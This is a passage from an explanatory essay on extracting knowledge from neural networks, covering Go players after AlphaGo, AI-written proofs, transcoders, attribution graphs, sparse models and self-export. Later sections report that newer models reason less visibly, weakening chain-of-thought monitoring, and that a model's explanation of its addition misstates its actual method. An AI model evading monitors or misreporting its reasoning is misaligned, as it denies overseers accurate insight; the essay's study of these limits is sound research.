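Nobody in this study put a new concept into words. The researchers could show which familiar ideas a concept was related to, such as gaining space, but the grandmasters learned it from examples. Learning from examples may be enough to improve someone's chess, but it would be much less reassuring in medicine, where other people need to be able to examine the reasons for a decision.

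### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a far larger scale. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Strong programs later became widely available to professionals. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

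Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that had not appeared earlier in the data, and those new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

The timing makes it likely that the programs contributed to the improvement, but the study can't show whether players understood more. If a professional memorized a program's surprising opening move and was the first to play it in a tournament, the study would count the move as novel and good, just as it would a discovery based on insight. There was also no comparison group of professionals whom the programs couldn't have influenced, so other changes in training could account for part of the trend. Because a program evaluated the moves, players who imitated programs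 would tend to score well. A better test of understanding would be whether players also improved in positions far from anything they could have memorized.

If the improvement does reflect learning, it poses a problem for microscope AI, because the players could have learned by watching programs play and practising with them, without anyone having to look inside a network.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

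Chess and Go programs show people moves, while AI systems in mathematics now write out complete arguments in which people can inspect every step. If having knowledge in readable form were enough, people should learn easily from these systems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way people say chess and Go have been.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The proof checker Lean had confirmed that proof and some of the others. But the next day Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the results. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz,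 had spent years working towards a proof of the conjecture, so she was about as well prepared as anyone to read this one. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its claims about one key component were scattered throughout, so she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to put them together.

Six weeks later, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading the proof at one line per second without stopping would take about 200 days.

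If the checker is sound, any theorem it accepts is true, but the check doesn't show why. This gap prompted a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. AI can now solve a problem before anyone understands the idea behind the solution.

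The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people can't acquire deep understanding passively, however good the explanation. They have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves. He finds that current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often messy and unnecessarily complicated. Human proofs can be hard to understand too. Cohn points to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it fully.

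People can also misunderstand what a theorem means even after Lean has checked its proof. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It states that if such a polynomial varies enough, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. This implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs while reading dramatically less of the input than classical computers need to. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem rules out one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It has no effect on the best-known quantum algorithm, which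 factors large numbers. Yet one computer scientist told his many followers on social media that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

### From 18 pages to five

The clearest example of people coming to understand what a machine found is the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and many computer scientists based other results on the assumption that nobody ever would. Anthropic's Claude found a way to lower it in October 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand the algorithm, and they simplified, strengthened and extended it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Their version takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

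The speedup has no practical value by itself. For a billion numbers, $n^{0.0008}$ is about 1.017, so the gain would be under 2% even if the new method added no overhead. The method's value lies almost entirely in the idea of computing only the needed entries of a large matrix product while sharing work between them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, so they knew the obstacle that Claude had overcome.

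Other researchers soon made the argument shorter:

| Work | Date in 2026 | Length | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | October | About 18 pages for the matrix method | First full explanation |
| Karingula and Lovett | October 14 | About 7 pages for the matrix method | Simpler rule, smaller speedup |
| Chan and colleagues | November 17 | About 5 pages for all of 3SUM | No matrix multiplication |

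In *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, Karingula and Lovett reduced the matrix method to one repeated rule, in which each output is the sum of six shared products minus one private product. They explored possible simplifications with the help of a large group of AI agents and refined the proof with OpenAI's tools.

In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues found a method that is easy to outline. It writes each number in binary and treats it as the set of places where it has a 1. If two numbers have no 1s in the same place, adding them involves no carrying, and the set for the sum is the two sets combined. For example, 101 plus 010 is 111. The task is then to find two non-overlapping sets that combine to give a third, which a known technique can do quickly. Most pairs of numbers do overlap, so the algorithm repeatedly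 scrambles the numbers at random until the right pair has probably been free of overlaps at least once.

3SUM belongs to a family of problems that ask whether $k$ numbers add up to zero, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left the larger cases open. Chan and colleagues' simpler method also gives faster algorithms for every odd $k$, whereas the matrix approach doesn't seem to generalize this way. This is good evidence for Cohn's view that understanding is useful as well as satisfying, since researchers got a new theorem by looking for a simpler explanation of one that Lean had already checked.

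Chan and colleagues also found an AI-generated solution on a public website that appeared to use the same central idea, so machines may be able to find the simple versions too. Lean had verified the solution, but no one had written an explanation that other people could learn from.

### How much catching up is possible

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof followed a similar path. Aaronson wrote that he hadn't yet understood it himself, but believed it because Lean had checked it and other experts had gone through and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). It organizes the argument into four main steps, connects each to earlier research, and uses weaker numerical bounds to make the key ideas easier to see. They used Anthropic's public models to help.

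In both cases, the readers were specialists who already knew the surrounding theory, and they put more effort into making the proof clear than into getting the best possible numbers. They could ask AI models for help with confusing passages. With those advantages, they produced a usable explanation within weeks. But these are two of the year's most prominent results, in fields with plenty of eager experts, and most of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release won't attract as much attention. No one has tested how well readers of the new expositions can use the ideas, as Schut and colleagues did with their grandmasters.

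Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on the website Proofs and Prompts, he argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting what an AI system produces may also take "a village of mathematicians". This is a reasonable standard for a theorem, since different people can understand different parts and Lean can check that they fit together. It is harder to apply to microscope AI, where someone has to use the knowledge to make a decision, often before a group of experts has had time to study it.

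## What has been extracted from large language models

Microscope AI and the original version of Tegmark's programme both depend on tools for reading a capable network. With existing tools, researchers can partly explain how a large language model reached a particular answer. They can explain a few very simple skills almost completely, but only in small models trained for the purpose.

### Why the methods for small networks stall

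The D-RASP decompiler could discard most of a small transformer because the transformer had learned only one task. A language model uses the same weights to translate French, write Python and answer questions about tax law, so no single task shows which parts to keep. Most of its neurons also seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by labelling neurons one by one.

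The usual explanation is superposition, an idea that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2022. A model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and lets the concepts overlap. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts. The two neurons' values define a point in a plane, and each concept gets its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To read off how strongly a concept is present, the model measures how far the point lies in that concept's direction:

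| Concepts present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model treats negative readings as zero, it correctly detects any one or two of the three concepts. When all three occur together, they cancel out and it detects nothing. This works only if few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. A model with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other, but anyone who looks at a single neuron sees a mixture of concepts.

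Cammarata and others at Goodfire think neurons are already fairly free of this mixing. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) summarizes their evidence in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. In models that use only some of their neurons for each word, switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons also seemed to fire in one kind of context and for one reason. If this holds up, superposition is a smaller obstacle than most researchers have assumed. However, testingthewaters also notes that the field set out to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it there.

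### Readable substitutes for parts of a model

Sparse autoencoders, which biologists have used on protein and genome models, are an attempt to undo superposition. A close relative, the transcoder, can also take the place of part of the model. Both have the form

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a,$$

where $x$ is the model's internal state at some point, $a$ lists how active each feature is, and $\sigma$ sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes

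$$\|y-\hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{a penalty on active features}),$$

so that a few features at a time have to account for $y$ as well as they can.

In a sparse autoencoder, $y$ is $x$, so the result is the same state written in terms of features. In a transcoder, $y$ is the output of a layer of neurons when its input is $x$. The transcoder learns to produce that output from $x$, so researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder.

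Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoders are "cross-layer", meaning that a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction error below is the typical gap between $y$ and $\hat{y}$, relative to the size of $y$, and a token is a word or a piece of one:

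| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in the 18-layer model and tested the substitute on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out words that are easy to guess. The substitute's top choice for the next token matched the original's, and was therefore correct, on 50% of these prompts.

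That is a large loss, although the match would probably be higher on ordinary text, and it improved with larger transcoders. The substitute also relied on the original model's attention, so a good part of the computation was still a black box.

### Tracing one answer at a time

Errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues don't rely on the bare substitute to explain a particular answer. They run the original model on one prompt, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer, and hold the attention fixed at the values it had on that prompt. This patched version matches the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt. It also makes the direct effect of one feature $s$ on another feature $t$ very simple:

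$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between features, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program keeps the ones that matter most. It typically removes nine tenths of the points in the graph, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.

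Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make Austin a more likely answer. A more direct path, which bypassed the Texas features, also contributed. To check this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features that had been active in a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. In another case, Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. The researchers found planning features like these in about half the poems they studied.

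These are real findings about how a language model works. The intervention on Texas is strong evidence because it changed the original model's answer in the predicted way. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

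Many of the failures come from attention, which the method holds fixed. When asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, Haiku correctly picked B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that fires after option B, but it didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because attention had done that step. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters. Almost every point in the graph for those letters was an uninterpretable correction for the transcoder's errors.

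The features can also be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. A feature that looks like "say during" covers only some of the contexts in which the model outputs that word. They also mislabelled several features for two-digit addition when they had only text examples to go by, although researchers can check these features on every possible problem.

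Attribution graphs also have a more basic limitation for extraction. Each graph describes what the model did on one prompt, like a log of a single program run, but a replacement needs the equivalent of the program's source code. The nearest thing to that is the set of connection strengths between features that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues could make sense of these for addition, but mostly found them hard to understand, partly because unrelated features still have connections between them.

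Since May 2025, researchers outside Anthropic have been able to produce such graphs for openly available models, using software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Models with few connections

It might be easier to train a model that is untangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

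Researchers tested sparse models and ordinary, "dense" ones on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. The circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else in place badly damaged performance on its task, which shows that the models relied on these circuits.

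The researchers then interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each:

| Task | How the circuit works | Connections between its main parts and the rest of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close a string with the right kind of quotation mark | One neuron detects an opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type. | 41 |
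| Close a list with one bracket or two | One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of this description |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. Another uses the name to look up the type. | 100 |

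The circuit for quotation marks is the cleanest, and needs only 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections. Anyone who understands it could write its rule in one line of Python.

The bracket circuit led to a more interesting test. An average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one if the list is long enough. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation is right, because it predicted an error that nobody had built into the tests. (The D-RASP program for nested brackets avoids this by using the start marker as its unit.)

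However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made them both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case making the method more efficient wouldn't help much.

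For existing models, they suggest training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states at each layer. In an early experiment, they took a prompt with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to "single" and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. So far, researchers have mainly shown that they can use bridges to find and adjust a few simple concepts.

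### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models and looks for structure in the weights instead of in the neurons' activity. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) sets it out, the method splits a weight matrix into many simple components, each with a direction $v_c$ that it reads and a direction $u_c$ that it writes. When a state $x_t$ comes in, the matrix's output is approximately

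$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{c} g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is zero whenever component $c$ doesn't matter for the token at position $t$. A component might, for instance, read whether the subject of a sentence is plural and write a preference for a plural verb. Ideally, only a few components matter at a time, as with transcoder features.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how the method developed. The first version required the components to add up to the original network and allowed only a few to be active on each input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed far too much memory for big models. A later version uses the small read-and-write components and learns when each one matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to language models and allows more components than a matrix has rows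 or columns, so the components can also describe mechanisms in superposition.

This direction is promising for extraction because the components come from the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder only reproduces the model's activity and might do so by different means. But $g_{t,c}$ is itself a learned function of the input, so a readable program would also need a readable rule for when each component takes part.

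Researchers have made the most progress in explaining single weights in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. However, the sparse models still take the most compute to run.

### Cutting one skill out of a general model

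If researchers cannot explain a whole language model, they could try to extract one skill from it as a smaller network. This network would still be a black box, but it might lack dangerous abilities and be easier to understand or verify. For a similar reason, MIPS searched for the smallest network that could do a task.

A company could also train a narrow network from scratch, but Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that this can fail. They invented a task in which some of the input bits tell the network which groups of the other bits to look at, and the network has to say whether the number of 1s in those groups is odd. Each group has four bits, so the network checks four bits for one group and 16 for all four. Of 40 networks trained on both the single-group problems and the four-group problem, 27 learned the four-group problem. None of the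 40 networks trained only on the four-group problem learned it, even after two billion examples. The easier problems apparently gave the networks parts that they could reuse.

Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. But the task does give one reason a company might have to train a general model even if it wants only one skill.

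They then tried to extract one skill from a network that had learned two unrelated families of skills. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted skill, and pruned the neurons that mattered least. Performance usually dropped quickly, although a little more training could restore it. But even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could often restore part of the unwanted skill too. The two skills shared neurons, because ordinary training doesn't reward keeping them separate. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning for one skill permanently removed the other.

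A penalty during further training on the wanted skill helped a great deal:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here each group $g$ contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty for a neuron depends on the overall size of its weights, which pushes those of the least useful neurons to zero instead of shrinking every weight a little. Michaud and colleagues could then prune much more without the unwanted skill coming back.

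They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's output probabilities. On handwritten digits and in language models, they tentatively found that pruning produced better narrow networks than either distillation or training from scratch. So even when a skill is spread across a network, it can still be partly recoverable from the weights. Skills in the toy task have exact boundaries, but it is much less clear where a skill like "writing Python" ends and general knowledge begins.

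Developers can also plan the separation in advance. Anthropic has studied a way to train a language model that puts knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses in separate modules, which a company can then switch on or off.

### Keeping the network and studying it

Many interpretability researchers want to deploy the network and study its internals to make it safer, rather than replace it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that looking inside a model might let people find out what dangerous knowledge it holds and systematically block "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to reveal that knowledge. At present, developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

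Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for doing this without anything close to complete understanding. It considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it prefers questions that a partial answer can settle. For example, if a model put a security hole into important code, researchers could gather evidence about whether it acted deliberately or was just confused in that incident, without proving that the model is safe in general. Detectors that need little compute could also read a model's internal state and flag suspicious activity while it runs.

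The team also points out a problem that affects extraction at least as much. The most capable models reason in text before they answer, choosing each token partly at random. Most interpretability methods, including attribution graphs, explain the choice of a single token. A long chain of reasoning contains thousands of such choices, and changing one can change the reasoning that follows.

Keeping the network preserves everything it can do, a big advantage over any replacement that exists today. The drawback is that the network still makes the decisions. A replacement with a proof of its behavior would rule out certain failures in advance, whereas a monitor has to catch them as they happen. If the monitor reports nothing, it may simply have missed a failure.

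Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has moved in this direction. Lindsey explains that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while help with current models has become more urgent. Companies now monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but the newest models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

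Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful than the attempt at a full explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a simple one, the Jacobian lens, in a preliminary note. The lens estimates how small changes in the model's internal state affect what comes later, averages these effects over many positions in text, and uses the average to turn a state into a list of words. A newer version filters out positions that add mostly noise and more reliably shows the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. For instance, the lens might show "Texas" while a model works out the state's capital, but it doesn't show the procedure that leads from Texas to Austin.

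Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models are already based on tools that translate the models' activity into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For now, a company that keeps the network has to rely mainly on other safeguards. One of the most useful is reading the model's written reasoning, but this safeguard may be getting weaker.

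## Asking a model to write its knowledge as code

In self-export, a language model writes down what it knows. This avoids the difficulty of reading its weights, since nobody has to find the right features or decompile the model.

In 2023, Tegmark was still presenting a plan that divided the work between two systems. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (Mayer, 2023) covers a TED talk in which he described an "AI learner" that trains a network and a separate "AI neuroscientist" that turns what the network learned into something people can follow, such as a Python program. With self-export, the system that has the knowledge writes the program itself. Tegmark compares this to the way people can export what their own brains have learned without knowing any neuroscience.

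### The conjecture about intelligence

Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a system is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can write down. "Cats can't code," he said in his 2025 talk. A cat has learned a good deal about jumping but can't pass any of it on as a program, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. If the conjecture holds, a network close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it.

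If he is right, the networks that people have most reason to fear would also be the easiest to replace. But comparing cats with people gives only weak evidence for a trend. Cats have no language, so the difference may come from language rather than from intelligence in general. People also depend on mathematics and programming languages that others invented, and someone born 5,000 years ago, with much the same brain, could have written down far less. And experts gain intuition along with explicit knowledge, so as they learn, they may be able to write down more in total but a smaller share of what they know.

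The conjecture is testable in principle. For each task $t$ in a fixed set, let $D_t$ be the model's score when it does the task itself, and let $P_t$ be the score of a program that it wrote and that runs without it. If a score of 0 means guessing, one reasonable measure is

$$\text{extractable share} = \frac{\sum_t \min(P_t, D_t)}{\sum_t D_t}.$$

With the minimum, a program that beats the model at chess can't make up for one that can't recognise a face. The conjecture predicts that the share rises with stronger models, so a flat or falling share would count against it. Choosing the tasks is the hard part, because the share would be near 100% if most of them were sorting and arithmetic, and might be almost zero if most were image recognition. The experimenters would also have to stop the model from training a new network or improving its program by trial and error, because the program would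 then contain things the model hadn't learned beforehand.

Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. The closest evidence comes from experiments where language models write programs that simulate games or solve mathematical problems.

### Programs that contain the rules of a game

A code world model is a program that simulates some part of the world, such as a board game. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write them for ten games. They invented four of the games themselves, so that the model couldn't have seen them in training. The procedure was as follows:

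1. Record five games of random moves.
2. Give the model these records and the written rules, and have it write Python functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, and determine when the game is over and who won. For games with hidden information, it also writes a function that guesses what the player can't see.
3. Turn the records into tests. If the program predicts a wrong position, send the error back to the model and ask for a correction, up to 500 times.
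4. To play, run a standard search method that uses the program to try out 1,000 continuations before each move. The language model takes no further part.

For the five games without hidden information, the programs predicted at least 99.9% of new positions correctly, and the model needed between 2 and 17 calls on average to write them. Lehrach and colleagues then had the program and search play against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and report that their method did as well or better in nine of the ten games. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches each:

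| Game | Program's wins | Program's losses | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 17 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of war (new) | 68 | 118 | 16 |

A player that made an illegal move or failed to produce a valid one forfeited the game, and players weren't given a list of legal moves. The backgammon result therefore shows only that Gemini couldn't reliably produce legal moves in the required format. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are much better evidence that the program and search played well. Newer models would probably forfeit less often.

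Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls, the program predicted only about three quarters of new positions correctly. It beat Gemini because Gemini forfeited nearly every game, but on average it lost to a player that chose moves at random.

These programs contain little that the model already knew. The rules came from the prompt, and most of the playing skill came from the search. Lehrach and colleagues also had the model write optional functions that estimate how good a position is. These functions came closest to self-export because they draw on the model's own judgement about games, but they improved play in only two of the ten games. That result may understate the model's judgement, since an estimate adds little when the search can reach the end of a short game.

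*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tests what happens when the prompt leaves out a rule, in this case a tie-break based on the players' remaining material. The tie-break decided 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without the rule passed its check with a perfect score and was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in its search. But it scored 40.4% against an opponent that had the rule, when an even match would have given 49.5%.

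The check missed the rule because it used random games. If a random game triggers a rule with probability $r$, and missing the rule costs $c$ in playing performance, then a check with $N$ random games leaves an expected cost of

$$c\,(1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 0.025$, a check of five games misses the rule 88% of the time, and a check of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. A larger check can reject the faulty program, but it doesn't supply the missing rule. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, models from the GPT-5.4 family translated the rules they were given into code but never worked out the missing one, even from examples chosen to reveal it. Completing the written rules helped more than adding examples.

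### Programs found by search and scoring

Other systems have language models write programs for unsolved problems. The first well-known one was FunSearch, which *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied to the cap set problem. The aim is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a collection of lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, where no three different lists add up to all zeros modulo 3. For $n=2$, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break this rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

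FunSearch started from a fixed program that considers every list in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Each prompt gave it two earlier versions of the function, ordered by score, and it wrote a new one. FunSearch ran the new function, measured the size of the resulting cap set and stored the function for later prompts. After about a million attempts, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 lists for $n=8$, larger than any known before.

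Romera-Paredes and colleagues also noticed in the code that the priority function compared entries in mirrored positions, and used this to write a simpler construction by hand. On a related problem, they spotted a symmetry in the code that helped them find better solutions than the original program had found. This is close to what Tegmark wants from extraction, since people understood a machine's discovery by reading a short program.

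However, the discovery probably wasn't in the network beforehand. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known results shows that the model didn't simply retrieve them from its training data. They also found that the choice of language model made little difference, as long as it had been trained on enough code. The model seems to have supplied plausible variations, while scoring and selection were mostly responsible for the discovery.

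*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that depends more on the model. The system edits whole files instead of one short function, needs thousands of attempts instead of millions, and does better with stronger models. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

Its best-known result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best for this setting was 49. The language models made a series of edits to a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimization. For example, they added random noise to help it explore, and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole or half numbers. The models could have learned tricks like these in training, but the method itself came from running the improved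 program.

Later work has used the same loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found structures that strengthen results about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems, with five language models, to find out where the improvements come from. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimizer adjust only the numbers in them, with 24 tries each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. On one geometry problem, 100 rounds of search had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program produced a score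 of 0.886. In those runs, much of the language model's later work was tuning that a standard optimizer could have done.

In another experiment, they repeated the prompts that had led to breakthroughs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical attempt reached 76% of the original score. So the model could often find a good next step from the same prompt, although the prompt included programs the search had already improved.

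Some of the knowledge also comes from people. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the function that scores AlphaEvolve's programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The programs are still just as useful as replacements, because a good algorithm is equally good wherever it came from. But successful program search is poor evidence for Tegmark's conjecture, which is about how much of its existing knowledge a network can write down.

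### When the stated method isn't the one used

The main objection to self-export is that a model may write down a textbook method that has little to do with its own. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it got 95. They compared the explanation with an attribution graph of the calculation:

| Part of the problem | What Haiku said it did | What the graph showed |
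| --- | --- | --- |
| Last digit | Added 6 and 9 to get 15 | Recalled that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Tens | Carried the 1 and added 3, 5 and 1 | Estimated in parallel that the sum is near 92 |
| Answer | Put the digits together | Combined "near 92" with "ends in 5" |

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers, and nothing in training required its method to match its explanation.

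Other studies of addition find methods that no textbook teaches. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is one example, and Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a module that solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10, and the results (0, 4 and 4) together indicate 14.

Sometimes the model has no general method to report. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) examined a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digits of the two numbers being added from the model's internal state 87.0% and 98.1% of the time, but the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A language model with this weakness could still write `return a + b`, which would add correctly where the model fails.

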